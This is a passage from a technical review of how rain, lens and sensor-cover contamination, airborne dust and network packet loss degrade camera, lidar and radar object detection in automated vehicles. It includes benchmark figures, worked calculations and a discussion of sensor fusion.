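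*Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations* (Volk, Müller and colleagues, 2019) simulates rain on the assumption that the number of drops on the windscreen depends on the wiper frequency rather than the rain rate. A rough calculation supports this assumption. Between two wipes, a patch of glass runs into about *nvAt* drops, where *n* is the number of drops per cubic metre, *v* the car's speed, *A* the area that the patch presents to the oncoming rain, and *t* the time between wipes. Wang and colleagues give 271 drops per cubic metre at a rain rate of 1.2 millimetres per hour and 1,710 at 12. At 50 kilometres an hour, an area of 10 square centimetres collects about 15 drops in the light rain if the wiper passes every four seconds, and about 12 in the heavy rain if it passes every half second. Slightly fewer drops therefore collect before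 each wipe in the heavy rain, although it is ten times as heavy. Both estimates double if the car drives twice as fast. The real numbers are lower because airflow carries some drops past the windscreen.

Surround-view cameras have no wiper, so some manufacturers coat the lenses. A water-repellent coating makes water bead up, which helps gravity and airflow carry the drops away, but any drop that stays is more strongly curved. A hydrophilic coating spreads the water into a film that distorts the view less, provided the film is even. According to *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026), rain still affected the image with both kinds of lens in simulated drives. The paper describes sprays as only a temporary solution. Ultrasonic devices that shake the drops off cost more than 100 euros each, serve only one camera and need their own electronics.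 The paper proposes using air pressure instead.

### Detection in real rain

The effect of rain on detection is less clear in practice than the optics suggest. In *Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications*, Brophy, Mullins and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on daytime dashcam images from BDD100K, a large public driving dataset. They compared 2,903 images labelled as rainy with 27,365 others, using detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, without retraining them. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the average precision of Faster R-CNN fell from 0.39 to 0.38 in rain, while that of YOLOv8m rose from 0.311 to 0.313. Brophy and colleagues conclude that rain does not systematically harm detection.

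The results by object size are less reassuring. For objects larger than 96 × 96 pixels, the RTMDet detector's score, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, fell from 0.512 to 0.448 in rain. Scores for medium-sized objects were generally slightly higher in rain. Large objects are often close to the car, so the average across object sizes may hide a loss where the car has the least time to react. The detectors chose the wrong class less often in rain, but six of the seven placed their boxes less accurately.

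To find out why, Brophy and colleagues used hand-drawn outlines in 210 rainy and 1,905 other images to separate the objects from their surroundings. In rain, the colours of objects were 20% less saturated, and those of the background 26% less. Brightness varied 12% less from pixel to pixel in the objects and 14% less in the background, and only the background lost a significant amount of detail. Brophy and colleagues suggest that plainer surroundings make medium-sized objects easier to distinguish. However, they call this explanation speculative, and the contrast between objects and background fell slightly in the same images.

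Tremblay and colleagues had found a much larger loss in 2020 with images from nuScenes. They trained YOLOv2, an older detector, on clear images and then tested it on 1,000 clear and 609 rainy images from the front camera. Its mAP was 32.5% on the clear images and 16.3% on the rainy ones, a loss of half. Another table in the paper gives 24.7% and 11.1% for what appears to be the same test, also a loss of about half. A segmentation network's score fell from 40.8% to 18.7%, but that test used only 25 clear and 25 rainy images.

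These nuScenes images are dark, with a heavily overcast sky and unfocused drops on the lens. No falling rain is visible in them, so streaks can't explain the losses. In BDD100K, the dashcams sit behind a windscreen with wipers, and the "rain" label covers everything from downpours to streets still wet afterwards. Brophy and colleagues also left out night-time images. Drops and low light are therefore likely reasons for the difference between the two studies, but not the only ones. The detectors in the 2025 study are mostly newer and were trained on more varied images, and the 609 rainy nuScenes images come from only 15 scenes, which may have been harder in other ways.

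### Rain added by computer

Researchers can add simulated rain to a clear image to compare the same scene with and without it. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) presents a method based on the physics of falling drops, which Tremblay and colleagues extended a year later. A simulation first calculates the path of each drop larger than 1 millimetre. For each visible drop, the program picks a matching streak from a stored collection, adjusts its brightness to the surrounding light and blurs it if the drop is out of focus. It then adds the streaks to an image that already contains the haze from smaller and more distant drops. Finally, it restores the average brightness of the original image, as a camera's automatic exposure would. The method does not simulate drops on the lens, wet asphalt or darkness.

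In the 2020 tests, six detectors on KITTI lost at least 12% of their clear-weather score at 200 millimetres per hour, and three of them lost 25 to 30%. Segmentation networks on Cityscapes did much worse. They lost almost 60% or more in the heaviest rain, and one lost 85%. But rain this heavy is rare. Volk and colleagues cite 40 millimetres in one hour as an extreme for Europe, although short bursts can be more intense.

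Tremblay and colleagues also trained a network to give clear images the look of a rainy day, with wet roads and a gloomy sky. This change alone lowered YOLOv2's mAP about as much as streaks and haze at 100 millimetres per hour. When they combined the two at that rate, mAP fell to 7.5%. With streaks and haze alone, it was still 20.4% at 200 millimetres per hour, compared with 34.6% in clear weather. The appearance of the scene therefore seems to matter at least as much as falling drops. However, part of the loss may come from blur, which the image-altering network added because it could not separate the scene from the lens drops in its rainy training images.

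Wang and colleagues tested two newer detectors, YOLOv10n and YOLO26n, in artificial rain of 1.2, 8.5 and 12 millimetres per hour. For a light-coloured car close to the camera, both detectors kept a confidence of about 0.85 at every rain rate. For a darker car farther away, confidence fell from 0.6–0.8 to about 0.4, and at the highest rate YOLO26n classified the car as a truck. This is consistent with the optics of rain, since haze affects distant objects most and bright streaks are most visible against dark ones. The test covered only a handful of objects and did not include drops on the glass.

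### Rain rate, water on the glass and low light

The rain rate is the depth of water that falls on level ground in an hour. The same rate can consist of many small drops or fewer large ones, so Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) want testers to record drop sizes and speeds as well. The stated rate may also be wrong. Their paper, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cites measurements at an outdoor test track where a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced only 31.2.

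Volk and colleagues varied the rain rate and the brightness of 468 KITTI images together. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 50.4% on the original images to 2.9% in the worst case, and YOLOv3's from 48.4% to 0.2%. Both worst cases combined rain of 80 millimetres per hour with a quarter of the original brightness, so the effect of each can't be separated in these figures. The simulation also enlarged the drops on the windscreen as the rain rate rose, from a mean radius of 0.3 millimetres to 0.8, which increases the area a drop covers sevenfold. Part of the apparent effect of the rain rate therefore comes from water on the glass.

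A smaller experiment in the same work suggests that falling rain has a modest effect. Volk and colleagues filmed a stationary scene in real rain averaging 52 millimetres per hour, and again just after the rain stopped. They used a standard algorithm to find 20 distinctive corners in each image and match them with a dry reference image. On average, it matched 15.7 corners correctly during the rain and 16.3 afterwards. The streaks hardly disturbed the matching, which depends on edges but is a much simpler task than recognising a pedestrian.

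Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, kept the rain rate constant and varied the light instead. On a test track in Virginia, they filmed a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres in rain of 64 millimetres per hour, by day, at night and at night under streetlights. They also filmed a dry run by day. From each drive, they calculated the greatest distance at which a detector was still reliable. In daylight, rain shortened this distance considerably for a detector called Grounding DINO. The three rainy drives can show the effect of light, but without a dry drive at night, they cannot show how much rain worsens detection in the dark.

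In 2020, Tremblay and colleagues wrote that no labelled dataset with known rain rates existed. That is no longer entirely true. Besides the recordings from Virginia, *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes camera data from artificial rain at three measured rates and includes the drop sizes. But neither dataset separates water on the glass from rain in the air.

The rain rate alone therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how much performance a network loses. It determines the density of streaks and haze, but in ordinary rain, drops on the glass and a dark, wet scene probably explain more of the loss. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied the causes one at a time on the same real scenes. A useful test would record the rain rate, the share of the glass covered by water, the time since the last wipe and the light level.

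### Training with synthetic rain

If rain is rare in the training data, developers can add artificial rain to existing images and train the network on those too. Volk and colleagues did this with 6,800 KITTI images, varying the streaks, the brightness and the drops on the windscreen. As a comparison, they trained the same detectors with random noise in place of rain. They then tested them on 2,062 images of real rain from their own drives and from dashcam videos on YouTube. A detection counted only if its IoU was above 0.7. The table gives average precision in per cent:

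| Images added in training | Faster R-CNN, real rain | YOLOv3, real rain | Faster R-CNN, original KITTI | YOLOv3, original KITTI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.48 | 5.15 | 50.42 | 48.42 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.20 | 10.30 | 51.02 | 45.51 |
| Synthetic rain | 11.85 | 12.48 | 49.95 | 47.79 |

Training on synthetic rain gave the best results in real rain and lowered the score on the original images by less than one point. The scores in real rain were still very low. RRC, a stronger detector that had not trained on synthetic rain, scored 74.6% on KITTI and only 13.0% on the rainy images. Rain explains only part of the gap between the two datasets, because the rainy images are dashcam images from other cameras and countries. There was no dry set from the same sources for comparison.

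Training with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount and does not look like rain, achieved 62% of the improvement for Faster R-CNN and 70% for YOLOv3. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on disturbed images in general. However, training with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, lowered YOLOv3's score in real rain to 3.40%, so the kind of noise also matters.

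Tremblay and colleagues also found a modest improvement when they trained YOLOv2 with artificial streaks and haze. Its mAP on the rainy nuScenes images rose from 16.3% to 19.7%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to its clear-weather score. Making the training images also look as if they were taken on a rainy day brought almost no further gain. The test images contained no visible streaks, so the network cannot have improved by learning to ignore them. This again suggests that training made it more robust in general.

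Developers can also remove the rain from an image before the detector processes it. In the same nuScenes test, this raised mAP to 18.3%, less than retraining did, and it requires a second network to run on every frame. For estimating distances from a single camera, it worked better than retraining. However, Brophy and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which almost all rain-removal methods made detection worse, so making an image look cleaner to people does not necessarily help a detector.

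## Dust, rain and dirt in lidar and radar data

A lidar emits its own light, so it works both day and night. Dust and rain in the air and dirt on the sensor's cover weaken this light on its way to the object and again on its way back. Airborne dust barely weakens radar waves, but water on the radar's cover can weaken them considerably.

### How dust and rain shorten a lidar's range

If a laser beam hits a solid object that fills its whole width, the power that returns to the sensor is

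*P(R) = C·ρ·exp(−2αR)/R²*

Here *R* is the distance to the object and *ρ* is its reflectivity, the share of the light that it reflects. *C* combines the fixed properties of the sensor, such as the power of the laser pulse and the size of the receiving lens. The attenuation coefficient *α* is the rate at which the air removes light from the beam, and the exponent contains a 2 because the light travels the distance out and back. The formula divides by *R²* because the returning light spreads out, which happens in clear air too.

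When *α* is 0.01 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of roughly 300 metres, the exponential term reduces the signal to about 37% of its clear-air value at 50 metres (e⁻¹) and 14% at 100 metres (e⁻²).

The receiver also picks up sunlight and produces electronic noise, so the sensor accepts a pulse as an echo only if it exceeds a threshold. If the pulse is weaker, the sensor outputs no point, just as it would for open sky. If an object is just detectable at a distance *R₀* in clear air, its limit in dust or rain is the distance *R* at which *R·exp(αR) = R₀*. The table gives this limit for a light-coloured object with a clear-air limit of 200 metres and a dark one that reflects an eighth as much light and has a clear-air limit of 71 metres. The rain values use the attenuation formula of Tremblay and colleagues, and the dust cloud in the last row transmits 80% of visible light over 10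 metres.

| Air | *α* per metre | Signal left at 50 m | Limit, light object | Limit, dark object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, 10 mm/h | 0.0015 | 86% | 159 m | 64 m |
| Rain, 50 mm/h | 0.0043 | 65% | 120 m | 56 m |
| Thin dust or fog | 0.01 | 37% | 85 m | 45 m |
| Dense dust cloud | 0.022 | 11% | 57 m | 33 m |

Ordinary rain therefore reduces a lidar's range somewhat, but the sensor still covers the area close to the car well. The calculation assumes that infrared light fades as quickly as visible light, which is roughly true for drops and grains much larger than the laser's wavelength. *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (2020), a literature review, reports that 95% of the sensors on the market use a wavelength of 905 nanometres and that more expensive 1,550-nanometre sensors work better in rain. Water absorbs more light at 1,550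 nanometres, so the advantage probably comes from the stronger pulses that eye-safety limits allow at this wavelength.

### Points where there is no solid object

Dust grains and water drops also reflect some light back to the sensor. Because echo strength falls as 1/*R²*, even a weak reflector produces a strong echo if it is close. Suppose the front of a dust cloud 10 metres away returns as much light as a surface with 1% reflectivity, and a dark car with 10% reflectivity stands 50 metres away. The cloud's echo is two and a half times as strong as the car's would be in clear air, and the cloud weakens the car's echo further. A sensor that keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse places a point in the cloud and none on the car. Many lidars can record several echoes per pulse, which helps as long as the car's echo still exceeds the detection threshold.

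*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for lidar networks, adds simulated fog to clear scans by comparing two echoes for each point. It calculates the weakened echo from the solid object and the strongest echo from the fog. If the fog's echo is stronger, the point moves to a new position in the fog. Otherwise, the point stays where it was, with a lower intensity.

Rain produces fewer such points than dense dust because the drops are far apart. Electronics Online's *Heavy rain affects object detection by LiDAR sensors* describes a study in which researchers at the University of Warwick's WMG department simulated drives on roads in and around Coventry. The simulated lidar detected several raindrops as objects within 50 metres of the car and fewer between 50 and 100 metres. Real objects became harder to detect as the rain grew heavier.

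Spray from tyres is a harder case, because the drops form a dense cloud close to the road. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) recorded spray with lidar sensors, a camera and a radar at the same time. In the lidar data, the spray created clutter behind the leading vehicle, in the space that a following car must judge correctly to decide whether to brake.

According to *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021), research on the effects of sand and dust clouds is less mature for automotive lidar than for radar. The paper attributes both missed and false detections to the unwanted points that bad weather causes.

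### Dirt and water on the lidar's cover

The outgoing pulse and the echo both pass through the sensor's cover. If a film of dirt on the cover lets through a share *τ* of the light, the echo keeps *τ²* of its power. In clear air, echo power falls with the square of the distance, so the range shrinks by a factor of *τ*. For example, a film that passes half the light leaves a quarter of the signal and half the range. An opaque stain removes every point in the directions it covers. Dirt may also scatter light back to the detector, which can cause false points just in front of the sensor or mask weak echoes from nearby objects.

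*An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* reports measurements of the extreme case. Its test team drove a vehicle off-road through puddles and mud in Nevada, and after one day almost no light could pass through the front lidar's cover. The team later applied mud to a sensor's cover until it was equally dirty and aimed the sensor at a target 1.5 metres square with a reflectivity of 50%. Echo intensity fell by up to 95.1% and the number of points by up to 99.9%. The team wanted to observe a sensor under pure blockage, so these numbers do not describe an average drive on a muddy road, but they cast doubt on a suggestion in *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* that simple maintenance could control the long-term buildup of dirt on covers.

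A thin layer on a lidar cover can be as harmful as mud if it scatters light well. *Contaminations on lidar sensor covers* compared dew, dirt, artificial dirt, foam, water and oil on the covers of a single-beam lidar and a spinning 64-beam automotive lidar. Driving Vision News reports that dew, foam and a full layer of artificial dirt sometimes blinded the sensor completely in the experiment. Dew is a particular concern because it forms overnight on parked cars, even in good weather.

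The shape of a single water drop affects lidar data. *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* placed one drop on covers with four coatings and recorded missing points and weaker echoes. The contact angle in the table is the angle at which the edge of the drop meets the surface, so a larger angle means a rounder drop.

| Coating | Contact angle | Effect of a drop on the lidar |
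| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhydrophobic | 152° | smallest |
| Hydrophilic | 57° | second smallest |
| Almost hydrophobic | 82° | second largest |
| Hydrophobic | 90° | largest |

The common water-repellent coating did worst because it makes drops half-round, the shape most likely to divert the laser beam. The ranking is for drops that stay in place and doesn't account for how quickly they run off each coating, which matters at least as much on a moving car. Beam size also matters, because some lidars steer the beam with a mirror only a few millimetres wide, and a single raindrop can cover a beam that narrow.

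In laboratory tests of lidar, *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation* compared dust, bird droppings and insects with a standard test dust. More recently, TechWorks' *LiDAR noise factor testing* (2026) compared how current automotive lidars performed with drops of clear and muddy water on their surfaces. All these experiments measure points and signal strength, but none runs a detection network on the contaminated data, so they cannot show how much dirt makes a network miss a pedestrian.

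### What missing and false points change in a detection network

Many 3D detectors first sort the points into a grid. If the cells are 0.2 metres wide, the detector divides a point's coordinates by 0.2 and rounds down, so a point 30.13 metres ahead and 2.57 metres to the left falls into cell (150, 12). A small network summarises the points in each occupied cell as a list of numbers describing features such as height and intensity. A larger network combines neighbouring cells and calculates, for each place on the grid, how likely an object of each class is to be centred there and what size its box should be.

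A lidar that measures every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically places about 40 points, in eight rows, on a pedestrian who is 30 metres away, 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall. These points fall into two or three neighbouring cells. If a film of dirt removes three quarters of the rows, about ten points in two rows remain. The same cells are still occupied, but the points in them no longer span a person's full height, and the values the network computes may resemble those of a post or a bush. The confidence of the box falls, possibly below the level at which the system accepts it.

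An opaque stain on a lidar sensor empties all the grid cells in the direction it blocks. The grid then contains the same data as it would for a clear road, because an empty cell does not record whether the laser passed through it or never reached it. Lost data packets can leave a similar gap, but a gap caused by dirt stays in the same place in every scan.

Spray adds false points to cells that would otherwise be empty, and if a cluster of these points is about as large as a car, the network may output a box for it. Some detectors limit the number of occupied cells they process to keep computing time predictable. When false points push the count over this limit, the detector can randomly drop cells that contain a real object.

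Kong and colleagues measured such losses with eight simulated disturbances at three levels of severity. One, missing beams, is meant to imitate dust and insects on the cover. The table shows scores for two versions of the grid-based detector CenterPoint, averaged over the three levels. The nuScenes figures are a combined detection score, and the Waymo figures are an average precision that also counts the object's heading, so they can't be compared directly. The percentages in brackets can be compared between the datasets because they give the share of the score on clean data that remains.

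| Disturbance | nuScenes | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.0 | 63.6 |
| Fog | 35.0 (76%) | 43.1 (68%) |
| Snow | 31.2 (68%) | 58.6 (92%) |
| Missing beams | 35.2 (76%) | 54.4 (86%) |
| Vehicles with incomplete echoes | 32.5 (71%) | 57.0 (90%) |
| Wet ground | 45.4 (99%) | 62.8 (99%) |

The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams and produces a sparser scan to begin with, which may explain why losing beams hurts more there. Wet asphalt reflects much of the laser light away from the sensor, but this mostly removes points on the road surface, which matter little for detection. The benchmark does not simulate airborne dust or falling rain, and fog is the nearest substitute.

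The missing-beam test simulates a stain on the sensor, but its effect is milder. It removes randomly chosen beams, each of which forms one row of the scan, so every object loses some points but few objects vanish. An insect or lump of mud removes neighbouring points in one direction, which can hide a person while leaving the rest of the scan intact.

Training on thinned-out data has helped little so far. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned networks on pairs of full and randomly thinned scans and trained them to give matching outputs for both. CenterPoint's average error on Waymo across all disturbances fell by about 1%, and its error with missing beams fell by 2.7%.

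### Why radar copes better

Automotive radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, over 4,000 times that of a 905-nanometre lidar laser. A dust grain 0.05 millimetres wide is much larger than the laser's wavelength and blocks at least its own area of the beam, but it is tiny compared with the radar's wavelength and scatters almost none of the radar signal.

Raindrops are 2 or 3 millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength, and by standard propagation formulas heavy rain weakens radar waves about as much per metre as it weakens laser light. But the same attenuation shortens the radar's range less. A car fills only a small part of the wide radar beam, so the waves spread on the way out as well as on the way back, and the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. If both sensors can detect an object up to 200 metres away in clear air, rain of 50 millimetres per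 hour cuts the lidar's limit to 120 metres and the radar's to about 146. A radar also measures radial speed, which helps to separate the weak echoes of falling drops from those of cars.

The cover, or radome, is the radar's weaker point. Water strongly absorbs millimetre waves, so even a thin continuous film can remove much of the signal. Wet mud has a similar effect, but dry dust is far more transparent. If a film lets half the power through in each direction, a quarter of the echo remains. This reduces the radar's range to 71% of its original value (the fourth root of 1/4), whereas a lidar's range would fall to 50%. A single drop or insect does much less harm to a radar than to a lidar, because the radar's antennas are together far wider than the drop.

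Possenti and colleagues list studies of water and dust on radar covers, but describe research on radar faults in general as limited. A radar weakened by water can also be hard to recognise, because it outputs a shorter list of targets that could equally come from an emptier road. Mud on a lidar is easier to notice because it leaves a visible hole in the scan.

### What a second sensor adds

Since each sensor has different weaknesses, developers combine their data in one network, which is known as sensor fusion. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, tested how much this helps. They designed 27 simulated disturbances, each in five degrees of severity, and applied them to 24 detectors that use a camera, a lidar or both. The disturbances range from weather and sensor noise to distorted objects and misaligned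 sensors. The table shows mAP in per cent on nuScenes for one detector of each kind, averaged over the five degrees:

| Disturbance | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | BEVFusion (both) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Rain | 56.1 | 25.0 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Gaussian noise in the lidar points | 45.8 | – | 60.6 |
| Gaussian noise in the images | – | 15.0 | 64.4 |
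| Loss of part of the lidar's field of view | 20.8 | – | 27.2 |

When only one sensor is noisy, the other makes up for much of the loss. Image noise lowers BEVFormer's score by almost two thirds but BEVFusion's by only 6%. Kumar and colleagues also found that lidar and radar reduce the damage from dirty cameras.

The last row, which comes closest to mud on the lidar, is much less encouraging. The camera images are perfect in this test, and BEVFormer scores 41.7 with such images alone. BEVFusion has the same images plus the remaining lidar data, yet scores only 27.2, and the other two fused detectors score slightly lower. BEVFormer is a different network, so the comparison isn't exact, but the fused detectors clearly do not fall back on the cameras when lidar data is lost. A likely reason is that almost every object had lidar points in training, so the networks learned to treat an area without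 points as empty.

How much a network depends on each sensor varies with its design. Image noise lowered the score of the fused detector FUTR3D by 12.9% on average, but that of TransFusion, another fused detector, by only 2.5%. When errors in the car's estimated motion distorted the lidar points, FUTR3D did better, scoring 31.9 while TransFusion fell to 9.0. Dong and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness to image disturbances and to lidar disturbances.

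Tests on KITTI show that a second sensor can make detection worse. In simulated rain, the average precision for cars fell from 84.4 to 51.6 for the lidar-only detector PV-RCNN, and from 85.9 to 41.3 for Focals Conv, which uses lidar and a camera. In fog, PV-RCNN scored 79.5 and Focals Conv 44.6. Both weather simulations disturb the images as well as the points, and the fused network takes in the errors of both. When only the lidar points were noisy, Focals Conv scored 82.1 and PV-RCNN 65.1.

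On nuScenes, fusion did not have this disadvantage in rain. Dong and colleagues suggest that the rainy drives in the nuScenes training data made the networks more robust. But the fused detectors tested on nuScenes also combine the data differently, so the cause is unclear. The simulated rain may also be too mild, since the lidar detector PointPillars scored 27.69 without rain and 27.71 with it. None of the 27 disturbances includes road spray or dirt on the camera glass.

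Dong and colleagues report that detectors with higher scores on clean data are generally more robust, whereas Kong and colleagues found that better detectors become less resilient. The two groups partly measured different things. With missing beams on nuScenes, the most accurate lidar detector in *Robo3D* still had the highest score, 36.2, but it kept 72% of its clean score, while the least accurate one kept 78%. Someone choosing a detector for a vehicle needs the absolute score under disturbance, because a weak detector that loses little may still find fewer pedestrians.

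### Fusion research since 2024

Later benchmarks and networks concentrate on disturbances that affect both lidar and camera. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) added such disturbances to nuScenes to test the fusion of the two sensors. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) presents a network trained only on clean data and tested on disturbances including snow, fog and motion blur in both sensors at once. The paper reports better results than competing networks, especially in severe cases such as a lidar reduced to a single beam. Testing with unseen disturbances is more realistic because developers cannot include every pattern of dirt in the training data.

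*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares its fusion detector with others on the disturbances from Dong and colleagues. A separate test varies the type of noise used in an early stage of training and the type used in evaluation, to check whether a network has learned only one type of noise.

Another approach is to restore the data before detection. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) does this for images and lidar scans in simulated rain, fog and strong sunlight. It also uses DENSE, a dataset with real fog at visibilities from 20 to 100 metres, so its evidence depends less on simulation. Filling gaps in a lidar scan carries the same risk as in camera images.

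### When the same rain reaches every sensor

Fusion is most valuable when the sensors fail at different times. If a lidar and a camera each missed a pedestrian in about 1% of frames, and the misses were independent, both would miss the pedestrian in about one frame in 10,000.

Rain breaks the assumption that the two sensors miss pedestrians independently. Suppose it rains 5% of the time, and each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians in rain and 0.5% in dry weather. Each then misses about 1% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same pedestrian at a rate of 0.05 × 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.005², or about 0.05%, five times the 0.01% found by multiplying their overall rates. If every miss in rain comes from spray that hides the person from both sensors, the joint rate rises to about 0.5%, or one frame in 200. Testing each sensor separately would give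 the same 1% in all these cases and could not reveal the difference.

In the recordings from *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, spray degraded both the camera and lidar data. When the test car drove close behind another vehicle, it was completely inside the spray. Drops on the windscreen and sensor covers blocked the view around the vehicle ahead, and the airborne spray reduced contrast in the camera image and caused clutter in the lidar data. An active cleaning system could not keep the view clear at short distances, because new spray hit the windscreen constantly. One lidar stayed free of drops because the whole unit spins and throws the water off, but the spray in the air still affected it. Only the radar detected the vehicle ahead throughout.

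Placing sensors apart can make their failures more independent. The same insect rarely hits both a lidar on the roof and the windscreen in front of a camera, while two sensors behind one windscreen may share a smear. If one tank supplies all the washers, none of the sensor covers can be washed when it is empty. Separate placement and separate tanks don't help against airborne spray, which surrounds the whole car.

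Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. The vehicle may then keep driving with a degraded lidar until the camera fails too. A fused network would need a separate signal to show whether lidar points are missing because the sector is blocked or because the road is free, much as a planner needs a camera's soiling mask. In dense spray, the car may have to rely mainly on its radar, which can measure the distance and speed of the lorry ahead but gives little help in recognising a pedestrian at the roadside.

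## Packet loss and damaged frames on the way to the network

Even if a camera's lens is clean, its images can be damaged when bits change or packets are lost on the way to the perception network. An intact frame can also arrive too late to be useful.

### The links and their buffers

Many vehicle cameras use a direct serial link, a cable that runs from one camera to one receiver and carries the pixels as a continuous stream. *Enhancing State Estimator for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a race car with four cameras on GMSL, a common link of this kind. No other device shares the cable, so other traffic cannot take the camera's bandwidth, and the chips at each end need to buffer only a small part of the image. The receiver writes the frame into the computer's memory. If the software does not fetch it in time, the next frame may overwrite it.

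Ethernet splits data into packets, so many sensors can share one network. *Automotive Ethernet for vision-based ADAS*, an industry interview in Embedded Computing Design, presents this as Ethernet's main advantage over serial links, at slightly lower throughput. Automotive versions run at 10 megabits to 10 gigabits per second, according to lecture notes from Linköping University. A 2024 presentation to the IEEE 802.3dm Task Force, a standards group for Ethernet links, lists buffers in the transceiver chip, in the part that assembles and checks packets, and in the camera application.

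Overflows are most likely in a switch, where several incoming connections can lead to a single outgoing one. The *TSN Switch Tuning Guide* describes a switch whose outgoing queues each hold only about 2 kilobytes, enough for two 1-kilobyte packets. Developers can reduce the risk with spare capacity. The research car in *JKU-ITS Automobile for Research on Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) has three cameras and three lidars on ports of 1 gigabit per second, and their shared link to the computer runs at 10 gigabits per second, several times what the sensors need.

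After the buffer for incoming packets, frames can also wait in queues between programs. Programs pass the assembled frames to each other as messages, often using the robotics framework ROS 2 and the messaging layer DDS, and each receiving program has a queue for a fixed number of messages. If a detector needs 80 milliseconds per frame but a new frame arrives every 67, a queue of ten frames fills in about four seconds. After that, the program loses one frame in six, and if it always processes the oldest frame first, each frame it processes has waited about 800 milliseconds. With a queue of one, it would lose just as many frames but process much fresher ones. A longer queue helps during a short burst of data, but not when the receiver is always too slow.

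### A buffer that overflows at 75% load

Suppose a camera records 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 12 bits each, 15 times a second. Each frame is 3.11 megabytes, and the camera produces 373 megabits per second on average. Two such cameras feed a switch with one output to the computer, and all three connections run at 1 gigabit per second. Without packet headers, the two cameras' data takes up 75% of the output's capacity on average. The output has a 512-kilobyte buffer.

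The cameras do not send evenly, however. Each one sends its frame at the full speed of the link, which takes 24.9 milliseconds, and then waits for the next frame. If both start at the same instant, the switch receives data twice as fast as it can pass it on. With 1,400 bytes of image data per packet, the overflow develops as follows:

| Time after the start | At the switch |
| --- | --- |
| 0 ms | Two packets arrive for every one that leaves, and the queue grows |
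| 4.1 ms | About 366 waiting packets fill the buffer |
| 4.1 to 24.9 ms | Each departing packet makes room for one of the two that arrive, and the switch discards the other |
| 24.9 ms | Both cameras finish sending |
| 29.0 ms | The buffer is empty |
| 29.0 to 66.7 ms | The output is idle until the next two frames |

The cameras send 6.22 megabytes in total. While they are sending, the output passes on 3.11 megabytes and the buffer stores another 0.51. The remaining 2.60 megabytes, 42% of the data, are lost. The average load measured at the output would be only about 43%, because the discarded packets never reach it.

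If the second camera starts half a frame interval later, the bursts no longer overlap and no data is lost. A delay of 20.8 milliseconds is enough, because the buffer can absorb a short overlap. But if the delay also applies to the exposure, the two images show different moments. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car moves 46 centimetres in half a frame interval, which matters to a network that combines both images. The cameras can avoid this by exposing at the same time and sending one after the other, provided the second has enough memory to hold its frame.

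Cameras that run on their own clocks produce a more confusing, intermittent fault. If the clocks differ by 50 parts per million, the cameras drift through all possible timing offsets in about 22 minutes. The system loses packets for roughly 14 of those minutes and works perfectly for the other eight, so a five-minute test could miss the problem.

### How small losses add up

The frame in this example needs 2,222 packets. If each packet is lost independently with probability *p*, the whole frame arrives with probability (1 − *p*)^2222.

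| Packet loss | Frames that arrive whole | Damaged frames at 15 frames/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001% | 99.8% | one every 30 seconds |
| 0.001% | 97.8% | one every 3 seconds |
| 0.01% | 80% | 3 per second |
| 0.1% | 11% | 13 per second |

Losing one packet in 10,000 damages one frame in five. If the software throws away incomplete frames, it loses three in a row about every ten seconds. The network then goes 267 milliseconds without a new image, and in that time a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 3.7 metres.

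Real losses often come in bursts, because one overflow discards many packets in quick succession. If the average loss is still 0.01% but comes in bursts of 100 consecutive packets, only about one frame in 430 is damaged instead of one in five, but each damaged frame loses much more of the image. A packet contains 933 pixels, about half a row, so a burst removes a band 49 rows high. If the camera's view is 50 degrees wide, a pedestrian 70 metres away is about 50 pixels tall and could disappear almost completely. A tester therefore needs to know the burst length as well as the average loss.

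### Gaps, old frames and missing sectors

The perception network's input depends on how the software handles an incomplete frame. If it fills the missing rows with zeros, the image has black stripes. If it reuses memory that still holds an earlier frame, the gap shows the same rows from that frame. This is hard to notice when the car is stationary, but when it is moving, a pedestrian's legs can appear displaced from the body. If the software places the received packets one after another, everything after the gap moves forward. In raw data, this can also assign pixels to the wrong colours of the filter mosaic.

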